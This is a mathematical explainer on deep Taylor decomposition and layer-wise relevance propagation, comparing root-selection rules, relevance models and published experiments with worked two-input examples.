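Here wᵢ⁺ is the weight if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If all the inputs with positive weights shrink to zero, nothing is left to activate the neuron, so there must be a root along the way. For h₁, only x₁ moves, so the root is (1, 1) and the scores are (2, 0). This rule is the same as the earlier αβ rule from Bach and colleagues with α = 1 and β = 0.

**Bounded pixels: the z^B rule.** Suppose each pixel has a lowest value lᵢ ≤ 0 and a highest value hᵢ ≥ 0. The z^B rule moves every pixel towards the allowed value that is worst for the neuron, which is the lowest value for a positive weight and the highest for a negative weight:

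Rᵢ = (qᵢ / Σₖ qₖ) · R, where qᵢ = xᵢwᵢ − lᵢwᵢ⁺ − hᵢwᵢ⁻

Here wᵢ⁻ is the weight if it is negative and 0 otherwise. With pixels between 0 and 3, the worst case for h₁ is (0, 3), and the direction is v = (2, −2). The root is (4/3, 5/3) and the scores are (4/3, 2/3). The extra terms in the denominator of the z^B rule keep the scores from being negative. They look like the small constant ε that Bach and colleagues added to another rule, but that constant is there to avoid dividing by zero.

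The guarantee requires zero to lie within the bounds. If pixels ranged from 1 to 3, a neuron computing max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) would be active everywhere in the domain, so it would have no root there.

| Rule | Direction v | Root | Distance from x | Scores of x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | (2, −1) | (1.2, 1.4) | 0.89 | 1.6, 0.4 |
| z | (2, 1) | (2/3, 1/3) | 1.49 | 8/3, −2/3 |
| z⁺ | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | 1.00 | 2, 0 |
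| z^B, pixels in [0, 3] | (2, −2) | (4/3, 5/3) | 0.94 | 4/3, 2/3 |

The gradient is (2, −1) in every row, so the rules differ only in their displacements. The w² and z^B rules raise x₂ to reach the root, so x₂ gets a positive score, as it did with the nearest root of the whole network. The z rule lowers x₂ and gives it a negative score. The z⁺ rule leaves x₂ unchanged and gives it a score of zero.

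### Why the z^B rule is consistent

We can prove conservation and positivity for the z^B rule in a few lines, following the supplement by Montavon and colleagues. Each weight is the sum of its positive and negative parts, wᵢ = wᵢ⁺ + wᵢ⁻, so we can rewrite the numerator as

qᵢ = (xᵢ − lᵢ)·wᵢ⁺ + (xᵢ − hᵢ)·wᵢ⁻

The pixel is never below its lower bound, so both factors in the first product are zero or positive. It is never above its upper bound, so both factors in the second product are zero or negative. Both products are therefore at least zero, and so is qᵢ. Since R is also at least zero, no score can be negative.

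Relevance is conserved because the fractions qᵢ / Σₖ qₖ sum to 1, so the inputs together receive exactly R from each neuron. Over all neurons, they receive Σⱼ Rⱼ = Σⱼ hⱼ = f.

The denominator is zero only if every qᵢ is zero, which means that each pixel with a positive weight is at its lower bound and each pixel with a negative weight is at its upper bound. Because the lower bounds are at most 0 and the upper bounds at least 0, no pixel then contributes positively to the weighted sum. The bias is not positive either, so the neuron is inactive and has no relevance to distribute.

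The last step fails if the bias is positive, because the bias alone could then activate the neuron. The neuron would have relevance to distribute, but the formula would not determine which inputs receive it.

### The slope at the hinge

All four roots lie on the boundary where the ReLU h₁ switches on. As at other such boundaries, we take the slope from the active side, where it is (2, −1), rather than the inactive side, where it is (0, 0). In their book chapter, Samek and colleagues ensure this by placing the reference point in the active region.

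Sixt and Landgraf note that the expansion is equally valid at any point where the neuron is active. But expanding at (1.6, 1.2), halfway to the w² root, would leave half of the relevance unassigned.

The explanation also depends on the function's slope at the root. In *Unlocking Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Autoencoders*, Kobayashi, Khasanova and colleagues (2023) explain the error of an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. The error is zero only when the reconstruction is perfect, so there is only one root. If the error is the average squared difference, its slope at that root is zero, and a first-order expansion assigns zero relevance to every feature. They therefore had to use the second-order terms, which work here because none of them mixes two features. If the error is the average absolute difference, its slope changes abruptly at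 the root. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest taking the derivative there to be zero, but that would also make the first-order terms zero. Their final rule, which gives each feature its own share of the absolute error, follows only if one takes the slope from the side of the actual reconstruction, much as for a ReLU neuron.

### A separate root for every neuron

In the layer-wise method, each neuron has its own root, so there is no single root image like the photograph with the blurred building.

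Suppose the output is h₁ + h₂, so that h₂ = max(0, −x₁ + 3x₂) has a relevance of 1 at (2, 1). Under the z⁺ rule, the root of h₁ is (1, 1) and the root of h₂ is (2, 2/3). At (1, 1), h₂ has an activation of 2, up from 1 at the actual input. The scores are (2, 0) from h₁ and (0, 1) from h₂, which add up to (2, 1), but they come from two different root points, neither of which switches off both neurons.

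Such an input exists here, at (0.6, 0.2), but it is about 1.6 away from x, while the two separate roots are 1 and 1/3 away. Separate roots can stay closer to the actual input, but they make the heatmap harder to describe, because it no longer reflects a comparison with a single other image. A layer of 400 neurons may involve 400 comparisons, each with a different image that nobody has looked at.

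Using so many roots adds little computation. Montavon and colleagues write all the rules as matrix multiplications that process a whole layer at once. For the z⁺ rule, one computes the layer's weighted sums using only the positive weights, divides each neuron's relevance by its sum, sends the results back through the same weights, and multiplies by the input values. For h₁ this gives a sum of 4, a ratio of 2/4 = 0.5, and a score for x₁ of 0.5 · 2 · 2 = 2, the same as before.

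### Does the input domain determine the rule?

In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues recommend a default rule for each type of input: z⁺ for ReLU activations, z^B for pixels and w² for real values. However, the range of allowed inputs doesn't necessarily determine a single root point. All four roots in the table have coordinates between 0 and 3, so all four are possible inputs if the pixels range from 0 to 3.

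The domain can exclude a root in other cases. At the input (3, 2.8), the activation of h₁ is 2.2 and the w² root is (2.12, 3.24), whose second pixel exceeds the maximum of 3. The z^B root, about (1.94, 2.87), is within the bounds. So the domain can be a reason to reject the w² rule, but not to prefer the z^B rule to all the alternatives. The z^B rule does not even choose the nearest root in the domain, since at (2, 1) the w² root is allowed and slightly closer. Montavon and colleagues acknowledge that their rules for restricted domains do not find the nearest root. The rules search along a single line segment because finding the nearest root in a restricted domain can be difficult.

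Sixt and Landgraf conclude that the input domain is not a sufficient criterion, because it does not give a unique solution. For a single neuron, we can see how much freedom is left by working backwards. Choose any scores sᵢ that sum to R, and set

x̃ᵢ = xᵢ − sᵢ/wᵢ

If no weight is zero, the weighted sum at x̃ is R − Σᵢ sᵢ = 0, so x̃ is a root, and expanding there returns the scores we chose. Every conservative split of a neuron's relevance therefore corresponds to some root. Restricting h₁ to pixels between 0 and 3 leaves the roots on the line between (0.5, 0) and (2, 3), which give scores from (3, −1) to (0, 2). This range includes every way of splitting 2 into two non-negative parts. For this neuron, the Taylor expansion, the domain and the consistency requirement together do not rule out any consistent heatmap, so the choice of search direction determines the result.

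The z^B rule also requires us to choose the bounds. If we set the pixel range to 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 3, the direction at (2, 1) becomes (2, −9) and the scores change from (1.33, 0.67) to about (0.62, 1.38). Now x₂ has the higher score, although neither the network nor the input has changed. This makes some sense, since an x₂ of 1 is more remarkable when it could have been 10. The bounds are fairly obvious for ordinary images, but for a measurement with no natural maximum, the choice of bound could decide which input looks more important.

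#### The γ rule

The γ rule, from 2019, adds a parameter that controls the choice of root point. According to Samek and colleagues, the search direction is vᵢ = xᵢ for inputs with negative weights and vᵢ = (1 + γ)·xᵢ for inputs with positive weights. The rule is the same as the z rule when γ = 0 and approaches the z⁺ rule as γ grows. For h₁ with γ = 1, the direction is (4, 1), the root point is (6/7, 5/7) and the scores are about (2.29, −0.29). The negative score is closer to zero than under the z rule.

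Samek and colleagues write that the rule suits layers that receive ReLU activations because its roots have positive components. Sixt and Landgraf write that the roots can have negative components, for example when γ = 0. Whether they do depends on the bias. When γ = 0, the root is x multiplied by −b / Σₖ wₖxₖ. If an active neuron's bias is zero or negative, this factor is between 0 and 1, so the root cannot have negative components. The same holds for larger values of γ. But if we change the bias of h₁ from −1 to +1, its relevance becomes 4 and the root moves to (−2/3, −1/3), which no ReLU layer could produce. The justification therefore works for the networks in the original derivation but not for trained networks in general, which can have positive biases.

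When the bias is not positive, the domain allows every value of γ, so anyone using the rule has to choose γ on some other basis, such as the appearance of the heatmaps or a test of their quality.

#### Learning the direction from data

The direction can also come from the training data. In *Learning how to explain neural networks*, Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) treat an input as the sum of a signal, which carries information about the neuron's output, and a distractor, which does not. In their view, choosing a root means estimating the distractor, and the input minus the root is the estimated signal.

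They illustrate this with a linear model of two inputs. The signal y appears only in x₁, while a distractor adds the same random amount to both inputs. To recover y, the model has to subtract one input from the other, so its weights are (1, −1). Now suppose y = 1 and the distractor is 2, which makes the input (3, 2) and the output 1. We can compare the rules on these numbers:

- The z rule gives (3, −2), because it treats the entire input as signal.
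- The w² rule gives (0.5, 0.5), because it assumes that the signal lies along the weights.
- The actual signal is (1, 0), and multiplying it by the weights gives (1, 0).

The second weight only cancels the distractor, so a large weight does not mean an input carries information about y. The z⁺ rule also gives (1, 0) here, but only because x₂ has a negative weight and x₁ a positive one. If the signal also added half of y to x₂, the weights would have to be (2, −2) and the correct scores would be (2, −1), which the z⁺ rule cannot produce because it never assigns negative scores.

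The method that Kindermans and colleagues propose, PatternAttribution, learns a direction a (the "pattern") for each neuron. The aim is that once we subtract the estimated signal from the input, no linear function of what remains correlates with the neuron's output. If the estimated signal has the form a·y, this leads to

a = cov(x, y) / var(y)

so each component of the pattern measures how strongly one input varies together with the output. In the toy example, x₁ varies with y and x₂ does not, which gives the correct direction (1, 0). *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (2019) describes the result as a root search along the pattern, in which each input's share is wᵢaᵢ times the relevance. This is the general rule with v = a. The denominator disappears because Σₖ wₖaₖ = 1.

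Kindermans and colleagues tested this on every neuron of the image classifier VGG-16 and found that learned directions captured more of the information about a neuron's output than the weights did. This is good evidence against the assumption behind the w² rule, but weaker evidence for the learned patterns, because they were trained to satisfy the same criterion that the test used. A separate experiment, in which the researchers degraded images and measured the effect, also supported the learned directions.

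PatternAttribution chooses a root based on how the inputs vary in practice rather than on which inputs are possible, which seems a better basis. It still does not give a unique root. Covariance only summarises the data, and Kindermans and colleagues note that several estimators can satisfy their condition and present two. The method also needs training data, whereas the other rules need only the network and the input.

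### The one-layer MNIST experiment

Montavon and colleagues also tested the w² and z^B rules in their 2015 experiment on pairs of handwritten digits, which compared sensitivity analysis with nearest-root decomposition. Each image was 28 × 56 pixels, and the positive examples paired a digit from 0 to 3 with a distractor from 4 to 9. The network had exactly the structure used in the derivation. Its biases started at zero and were kept from becoming positive during training. All positive examples had the same target output, so each had about the same amount of relevance to distribute.

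Pixel values ranged from −0.5 for black to 1.5 for white, and these were the bounds for the z^B rule. The z⁺ rule would have been unsuitable because black pixels have negative values.

The comparison covered four methods:

| Method | Heatmaps | Sum of scores compared with the output |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | unbalanced, with relevance on the empty border | not designed to match |
| Nearest root of the whole network | selective but incomplete | much of the relevance lost |
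| w² rule | similar to nearest root, but blurred and not quite aligned with the digits | equal |
| z^B rule | blurred, but complete and well aligned | equal |

The formulas suggest why the last two rows differ. Under the w² rule, a hidden neuron gives a pixel the same fraction of its relevance whether the pixel is black or white, so the heatmap cannot follow the strokes of a particular digit very closely. Under the z^B rule, the fraction depends on the pixel's value. A black pixel gets nothing from a neuron with a positive weight for it, but gets the largest possible share from a neuron with a negative weight. This makes sense for the hole in a 0, where the absence of ink is evidence, but relevance can also spread to the black area around a digit.

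To check conservation, Montavon and colleagues plotted the network's output for each image against the sum of its pixel scores. If a method is conservative, all the points lie on the diagonal. They also plotted histograms of the individual pixel scores to check positivity, which a method violates if any scores are negative. The w² and z^B rules passed both checks, whereas nearest-root decomposition fell short on conservation and produced mostly positive scores. The histogram for the z^B rule had a shorter tail than those of the nearest-root methods, which means it spread relevance over more pixels and gave fewer of them very high scores.

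These plots mainly confirm that the code was correct, because the w² and z^B rules conserve relevance and avoid negative scores by construction. An equal split of relevance among all 1,568 pixels would also meet both conditions. The evidence that the z^B heatmaps were better than the w² heatmaps is visual, and the paper reports no numerical measure of whether the relevance was on the right pixels.

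The supplement also compares the new rules with the earlier ones by Bach and colleagues on the same network. Some settings of the earlier rules left relevance on the distractor digit or gave black areas negative scores, and the best settings varied between networks. But across the experiments, the earlier rules gave sharper heatmaps and assigned very little relevance to irrelevant parts of the image. Montavon and colleagues acknowledged this advantage and left explaining it to future work. The 2017 journal version kept the one-layer derivation but replaced this experiment with one on a network with two such layers, where the relevance of a neuron in the first layer is no longer just its activation.

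## Relevance neurons: repeating the expansion layer by layer

In a network with one hidden layer and an output that adds up the activations, each hidden neuron's relevance equals its activation. This is not true in deeper networks, or even in the full example network, where h₁ has an activation of 2 but receives a relevance of 4. To divide that relevance between x₁ and x₂, deep Taylor decomposition needs a function of x₁ and x₂ whose value is 4 at the actual input.

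Readers often miss that, below the top layer, the method expands a neuron's relevance rather than its activation or the network's output. It writes this relevance as a function of the activations in the layer below. Recent descriptions tend to obscure this distinction. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes the method as applying Taylor decomposition to network activations, and *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) describes it as approximating each neuron's computation. Both descriptions lead to the right formulas but omit the assumption that connects a neuron's relevance to its activation.

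### The relevance function of a hidden neuron

The output neuron f = max(0, 3h₁ − 2h₂) has a relevance of 4, equal to its activation. Its inputs are ReLU activations, so we use the z⁺ rule, which shares relevance among the inputs with positive weights. Only h₁ has a positive weight, so h₁ gets all 4 units and h₂ gets none. The same happens for any other input that activates f, so the relevance of h₁ is always

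R₁ = max(0, 3h₁ − 2h₂)

This function contains h₂, although h₂ does not feed into h₁. Raising h₂ lowers the output, which leaves less relevance for h₁. In general, a neuron's relevance depends on all the layers above it, because the score must be computed at the top before it can be passed back down.

The activations in one layer determine everything above that layer, so a relevance function exists in principle. Kobayashi and colleagues explicitly assume that a neuron's relevance depends only on a set of neurons in the previous layer. But the exact function contains the whole upper part of the network, and the layer-wise method was supposed to avoid expanding anything so complicated.

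Sixt and Landgraf give pseudocode for the exact recursion. At each root point, it recomputes the relevance of the layers above from the activations that the root point would produce. If every neuron has its own root, the number of evaluations multiplies from layer to layer, so two layers of 400 neurons could require 160,000 evaluations. The practical version instead uses the relevance at the actual input, which it computes only once.

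Montavon and colleagues therefore replace the exact function with a simpler one, which they call a relevance model. It predicts a neuron's relevance from the activations of a lower layer, and it has to be simple enough for a Taylor expansion.

### Deriving the relevance neuron

The simplest relevance model is a single ReLU neuron. In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues assume that the relevance of neuron k is its activation multiplied by a factor:

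Rₖ = aₖcₖ, where cₖ is positive and constant

The activation is aₖ = max(0, Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖ + bₖ), where aⱼ are the activations in the layer below. Multiplying a ReLU by a positive number has the same effect as multiplying its weights and bias by that number, so

Rₖ = max(0, Σⱼ aⱼw′ⱼₖ + b′ₖ), with w′ⱼₖ = wⱼₖcₖ and b′ₖ = bₖcₖ

This is the relevance neuron. It has the form of an ordinary ReLU neuron, but its output is the relevance of neuron k instead of its activation. For h₁, the factor is c₁ = 4/2 = 2, and doubling the weights and bias gives

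max(0, 4x₁ − 2x₂ − 2)

At x = (2, 1) this equals 4, as it should.

We can now expand the relevance neuron in the same way as a single ReLU neuron. If we search for the root along a direction v, the share that neuron j receives from neuron k is

Rⱼ←ₖ = (vⱼwⱼₖcₖ / Σᵢ vᵢwᵢₖcₖ) · Rₖ

The factor cₖ appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels, leaving the rule for the original neuron. The root point does not change either, because multiplying the weights and bias by the same number does not change where the weighted sum is zero.

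For example, the w² rule uses the squared weights 16 and 4 for the relevance neuron, and 4 and 1 for h₁. Both pairs give fractions of 0.8 and 0.2, so the scores of x₁ and x₂ are 3.2 and 0.8. The root is (1.2, 1.4) in both cases.

Because of this cancellation, the loose descriptions do not affect the calculation, but one can also compute a heatmap without knowing cₖ or checking that it is constant. The scores (3.2, 0.8) are non-negative and sum to 4 whether or not the relevance neuron resembles the true relevance function, so tests of conservation and positivity cannot detect a poor approximation.

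### The factor one layer down

To repeat the procedure, the relevance in the next layer down must also be an activation multiplied by a nearly constant factor. Under the z⁺ rule, the relevance of neuron j is

Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ⁺ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ⁺) · Rₖ

Every term contains aⱼ, so we can take it outside the sum and write Rⱼ = aⱼcⱼ. Substituting aₖcₖ for Rₖ then gives

cⱼ = Σₖ wⱼₖ⁺ · [max(0, Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ + bₖ) / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ⁺] · cₖ

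The fraction in square brackets is the activation of neuron k divided by the sum of its positive contributions. If the bias is zero or negative, the fraction lies between 0 and 1, and it shrinks as the negative contributions grow. For the output neuron of the example, the activation is 4, the positive contributions sum to 6, and the factor is 1, so c₁ = 3 · (4/6) · 1 = 2, as before. For h₂, the positive part of the weight is zero, so c₂ = 0 and h₂ has no relevance to pass on.

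The formula resembles the chain rule for derivatives, which also multiplies weights by factors from the layer above and adds up the results. Samek and colleagues describe the corresponding formula for the γ rule as a smooth variant of the chain rule. But cⱼ is generally not a derivative. For example, the derivative of f with respect to h₁ is 3, while c₁ is 2.

We can find the difference with the product rule. Written out, c₁ = 3 − 2h₂/h₁, which rises at a rate of 2h₂/h₁² = 0.5 as h₁ increases. The derivative of R₁ = h₁c₁ is therefore

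c₁ + h₁ · 0.5 = 2 + 1 = 3

Treating c₁ as constant removes the second term, which is a third of the slope in this case.

### Is the factor nearly constant?

Montavon and colleagues argue in their tutorial that cⱼ is approximately constant because it depends on aⱼ only very indirectly. The activation aⱼ appears in a sum over the neurons of its own layer, nested inside a sum over the neurons of the layer above, which dilutes its effect on cⱼ. The weights and biases are fixed, and the factors cₖ are approximately constant by the same argument applied one layer higher.

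We can test this by changing the number of neurons in the example. In the original network, halving h₁ from 2 to 1 while keeping h₂ at 1 reduces c₁ from 2 to 1. The change isn't diluted, because h₁ is the only neuron with a positive contribution. If we replace h₁ with 100 neurons that each have an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.03 into the output, their contributions still add up to 6 and the output stays at 4, but each neuron's factor is 0.02. Halving one of the 100 activations lowers that neuron's factor by only about 0.25%, so the argument works well in a wide layer when only one neuron changes.

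But the search for a root changes more than one neuron, because expanding Rⱼ in terms of the layer below means moving that layer's activations, and each of them may feed many neurons in the layer of neuron j. If all 100 activations halve together, the output falls to 1 and each factor falls from 0.02 to 0.01, as in the small network. In a trained network, some activations would rise while others fell, so the effect would probably be somewhere between these two cases, but we can't determine where from the nested sums alone.

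Sixt and Landgraf also doubt that the factor is constant. They write that a globally constant factor is impossible because a different input can produce a totally different output and hence a different amount of relevance. They allow that a local approximation could be correct if the root stays in the linear region of the input, where the gradient is constant. The example shows that even this is not enough under the z⁺ rule. As we move from (2, 1) towards the root of the relevance neuron, c₁ falls to 1.25 at (1.84, 1.08) and to 0 at (1.68, 1.16). The gradient stays at (8, −9) up to that last point because all three neurons are active.

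The variation comes from negative contributions. If the neurons above have no negative weights and no biases, the fraction in square brackets is 1 for every active neuron. The factor is then constant within a linear region and equal to the derivative. In the example, c₁ varies because of h₂, which makes the only negative contribution to the output. The assumption is therefore likely to be most accurate where neurons inhibit each other least.

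Diluting the effect of a single activation should be easiest in fully connected layers, because they have the longest sums. But Montavon and colleagues advise keeping the number of these layers low, because relevance in them tends to spread to too many neurons.

### How much the approximation changes the scores

The example is small enough that we can expand the true relevance function and compare the results. Because h₁ receives all the relevance, the true relevance function equals the network's output, which is 8x₁ − 9x₂ − 3 in the linear region of the input.

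| Function | Root | Scores of x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance neuron, w² rule | (1.2, 1.4) | 3.2, 0.8 |
| True relevance function, same search direction | (1.68, 1.16) | 2.56, 1.44 |
| True relevance function, nearest root | about (1.78, 1.25) | about 1.77, 2.23 |

The first and second rows use the same search direction and differ only in the function. The true relevance reaches zero much earlier, and x₂ gets a larger share because the true function is steeper in x₂. In the third row, the search direction also follows the gradient of the true function. This row matches the nearest-root decomposition of the whole network and reverses the ranking, placing x₂ above x₁.

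The w² rule is supposed to use the nearest root, but it finds the nearest root of the relevance neuron, not of the function that the relevance neuron replaces. The relevance neuron uses the weights of h₁, which leave out the path through h₂. That path is the main reason raising x₂ lowers the output.

A network this small is the worst case for the dilution argument, since each sum has only one or two terms. The reversal shows that scores can be consistent at every step and still produce a wrong ranking, but it does not show that rankings usually reverse in large networks.

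### Learned and training-free relevance models

In their 2015 paper, Montavon and colleagues propose two relevance models for deeper networks that alternate between detection neurons, which are ordinary ReLU neurons, and pooling neurons, which combine the activations of several detection neurons into one number. Both models copy this structure with a layer of ReLU neurons and a sum, so the single-layer rules apply to them.

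#### The min-max model

The min-max model learns to predict relevance from data. For a pooling neuron k, its prediction is

R̂ₖ = Σⱼ yⱼ, with yⱼ = max(0, Σᵢ xᵢvᵢⱼ + uⱼ) and uⱼ = min(0, Σₗ Rₗvₗⱼ + dⱼ)

Here xᵢ are the activations in the layer below and Rₗ are the relevances in the layer above. The model learns the weights vᵢⱼ and vₗⱼ and the offsets dⱼ by minimising the average of (R̂ₖ − Rₖ)² over the data, where Rₖ is the relevance obtained by first explaining the layers above.

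The term uⱼ acts as a bias that is never positive. It lets the upper layers switch off a feature that is present in the image but irrelevant to the prediction. For example, in the task with two digits side by side, a curved stroke can belong to either digit, and the lower-layer activations alone do not always determine whether the stroke is relevant.

After training, one applies the w², z⁺ or z^B rule with the learned weights vᵢⱼ in place of the network's own, so the heatmap depends partly on weights that the original network does not contain. The learned model does not need a constant cₖ, but it makes a similar approximation. The expansion treats the bias uⱼ as fixed, although uⱼ depends on the relevances above, which depend on the activations below. Montavon and colleagues consider this dependence weak.

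#### The training-free model

A large network may take weeks or months to train, and fitting a relevance model for each of its neurons would add to that. The training-free model avoids this by assuming that the z⁺ rule explained the layer above. The relevance of a pooling neuron is then a product of three quantities:

Rₖ = (Σⱼ xⱼ) · rₖ · dₖ

The first factor is the sum of the detection activations xⱼ that feed the pooling neuron. The pooling ratio rₖ is the pooling neuron's output divided by this sum. The top-down factor dₖ depends mainly on the relevance in higher layers and corresponds to cₖ in the tutorial's derivation. Montavon and colleagues treat both rₖ and dₖ as constant.

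Suppose a pooling neuron takes the maximum of two activations, 3 and 1. Its output is 3 and its pooling ratio is 3/4. Swapping the two activations or doubling both leaves the ratio unchanged, but raising only the second activation to 2 lowers it to 3/5. If the pooling neuron adds its inputs instead, the ratio is always 1. This is one reason the tutorial recommends sum-pooling or average-pooling over max-pooling.

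With rₖ and dₖ fixed, the relevance is proportional to a sum of ReLU activations, as in the single-layer network. Each detection neuron gets a share proportional to its activation, and the single-layer rules then divide that share among the inputs. Since the derivation assumes the z⁺ rule in the layer above, all layers except the first must use it. The first layer can use the w² or z^B rule.

| | Min-max model | Training-free model |
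|---|---|---|
| Inputs | activations below and relevances above | activations below, scaled by a factor from above |
| Weights | learned by minimising the squared prediction error | the network's own |
| Treated as constant | the bias uⱼ | the pooling ratio and the top-down factor |
| Cost | training, then a fast backward pass | a fast backward pass only |
| Conservation | up to the prediction error | exact |
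| Unique result | no, because training can reach different solutions | yes |

The training-free model conserves relevance because it divides Rₖ itself, regardless of how well the assumed function fits. The conservation row therefore does not show that this model is the more accurate one. The min-max model divides its own prediction R̂ₖ, so its errors appear in the total, where one can measure them.

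### The backward pass

With the training-free model, the whole method needs one pass up the network and one pass back down:

1. Run the network on the input and store the activations of every layer.
2. Set the relevance of the chosen output neuron to its score.
3. Go down one layer at a time. At a pooling layer, divide each neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their activations. At a hidden ReLU layer, use the z⁺ rule.
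4. At the first layer, use the z^B rule for pixels or the w² rule for unrestricted real values.
5. Return the relevance of the inputs as the heatmap.

In the example network, the relevance is 4 at the output and (4, 0) at the hidden layer. At the inputs, it is (3.2, 0.8) if they can take any real value. If they are pixels between 0 and 3, the z^B rule gives about (2.67, 1.33) instead.

No step searches for a root or uses a value of cₖ from the layer above. The matrix version of the z⁺ rule does compute the factors cⱼ, just before multiplying by the activations.

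The code can be confusing because it uses a neural network library's gradient routine. The sample code by Montavon and colleagues copies a layer, sets the copy's negative weights and all its biases to zero, and calls `backward` on it. This routine normally computes gradients, but here it only sends the ratios of relevance to positive sum back through the positive weights, so the result is not the gradient of the original network.

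The backward pass is fast. In 2020, Samek and colleagues timed layer-wise relevance propagation with a mixture of rules, which has the same backward structure, and found that it took about three times as long as running the network once. On VGG-16 it produced 204 explanations per second, compared with 5.8 for integrated gradients and 2.4 for occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time and measures how the output changes.

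#### Pooling and positive biases

For max-pooling layers, Bach and colleagues originally gave all the relevance to the most active neuron. If two neurons have activations of 1.01 and 1, the first gets all the relevance, and a tiny change to the image can shift all of it to the second. The proportional rule gives each of them about half, so the heatmap changes gradually.

Positive biases are harder to handle, because the derivation excludes them but trained networks usually have some. In their 2015 experiments on large networks, Montavon and colleagues treated a positive bias as an extra neuron that can receive relevance, by adding max(0, bⱼ) to the denominators of the z⁺ and z^B rules. If h₁ had a bias of +1 instead of −1, the positive contribution of x₁ would still be 4, but the denominator of the z⁺ rule would be 5. Then x₁ would receive 80% of the relevance and the bias 20%. The total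 is still conserved if we count the bias, but the heatmap sums to less than the output.

The tutorial's sample code removes the biases from the copied layer, so the inputs receive all the relevance. This restores the total but doesn't show that the inputs were responsible for the part due to the bias. The tutorial mainly recommends avoiding the problem by forcing biases to be zero or negative during training, which doesn't help with a network that someone else has already trained.

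### The demonstrations of 2015

Montavon and colleagues tested both relevance models on the task of finding a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distractor digit. The network had two layers of detection and pooling. The first had 400 detection neurons, summed in groups of four to give 100 intermediate neurons. The second had another 400 detection neurons, summed to give the output. The min-max model learned to predict the relevance that the z⁺ rule assigned to the intermediate neurons. In both versions, the z^B rule then passed the relevance to the pixels.

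Sensitivity analysis and nearest-root decomposition of the whole network gave noisy and incomplete heatmaps, and the researchers concluded that neither worked well with the extra depth. Both versions of deep Taylor decomposition gave complete heatmaps that looked much like those for the network with one layer. The researchers compared the heatmaps by eye.

They did measure conservation and positivity. Nearest-root decomposition gave positive scores but lost relevance. The min-max model nearly conserved relevance, the training-free model conserved it fully, and neither produced negative scores. As in the single-layer experiment, these results follow largely from the formulas.

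The similarity between the two sets of heatmaps is more informative, because the min-max model learned its own weights and did not depend on the assumption that relevance is a constant multiple of activation. If that assumption were badly wrong in this network, the two models' heatmaps would probably differ visibly. This is modest support for the training-free model, since the similarity is a visual judgement about one fairly shallow network, and both models used the z⁺ rule at the top and the z^B rule at the bottom.

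The second demonstration used two unmodified networks trained on ImageNet photographs, CaffeNet and GoogleNet. Searching for a root of the whole network would have taken too much computation at this size, so the researchers compared deep Taylor decomposition with sensitivity analysis. They used the training-free model with the z^B rule in the first layer and the z⁺ rule above it. They skipped the normalisation layers when propagating relevance backward and added up the relevance of the three colour channels.

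The deep Taylor decomposition paper showed heatmaps for eight photographs from Pixabay and Wikimedia Commons. Sensitivity analysis put most of its relevance on a few pixels, whereas the deep Taylor heatmaps covered the whole object. They highlighted the dorsal fin of a shark, the flame above some matchsticks, the wheels of a motorcycle and both frogs in a picture of two. They showed little relevance on distracting structure such as the wood pattern behind the matchsticks. The method did less well on sheep against a background of the same colour and on a scooter in a busy street, where it assigned a significant amount of relevance to the background.

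In a ninth photograph, of a volcano, the relevance followed the mountain's outline and lay on both sides of the edge, which makes sense because detecting an edge requires pixels from both sides. The enlarged heatmaps also showed traces of the step between first-layer filter positions, which is four pixels in CaffeNet and two in GoogleNet.

The researchers also made all of these judgements by eye. The heatmaps for the two networks were very similar, which they took as a sign that the method works regardless of architecture. But a method that depended only weakly on the network would also give similar heatmaps, and the demonstration doesn't rule this out. A heatmap that covers the whole object may also be wrong, since a network may recognise the object from only part of it.

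### A relevance model for distance-based classifiers

Relevance models are still used, including for classifiers that are not neural networks. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2025) applies them to k-nearest neighbours and support vector machines (SVMs). K-nearest neighbours takes a vote among the k closest training points, while an SVM adds up weighted similarities to selected training points. Neither has layers through which relevance could pass, so the paper first rewrites each classifier as a network.

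For k-nearest neighbours, each neuron in the first layer compares the input x with one training point uᵢ from the positive class and one training point uⱼ from the negative class:

zᵢⱼ = ‖x − uⱼ‖² − ‖x − uᵢ‖²

zᵢⱼ is positive when x is closer to the positive point than to the negative one. The squared terms in x cancel, so zᵢⱼ is a linear function of x. For example, if the positive point is at 4, the negative point is at 0 and x = 3, then zᵢⱼ = 9 − 1 = 8. In linear form, this neuron is 8·(x − 2), which is zero at the midpoint between the two points. The SVM version adds a constant. Two pooling layers then combine all the pairs into one score, g(x).

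The new network always predicts the same class as the original classifier. Its score has the same sign as the original score but a different value, and the heatmap divides up the new score.

The pooling layers give each pair a relevance of pᵢpⱼ·g(x), where pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of the two training points. All three quantities depend on x in complicated ways, so Bley and colleagues replace the relevance with

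R̂ᵢⱼ = [pᵢpⱼ] · zᵢⱼ

and treat the product in brackets as locally constant. This is the same step as Rₖ = aₖcₖ, with zᵢⱼ as the activation and pᵢpⱼ as the factor. It is especially accurate when one pair dominates, so that pᵢpⱼ is close to 1, or when neighbours of the same class are close together and the classes are far apart. The justification is nearly the opposite of the dilution argument, in which the factor is stable because no single neuron matters much.

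They handle the constant term of an SVM similarly. They represent it as an extra training point located at x and treat that point's position as fixed, even though it is different for every input.

The choice of reference point departs further from the original method. The researchers place it at a fraction η of the way from the origin to the midpoint of each pair. In the example above, η = 1 puts it at 2, which is a root, and the input gets a score of 8. For k-nearest neighbours they use η = 0.8, which puts the reference point at 1.6. The score is then 8·(3 − 1.6) = 11.2, but the relevance to be explained is still 8. They found that intermediate values of η gave the most accurate explanations, so the method keeps the relevance model but no longer requires expanding at a root.

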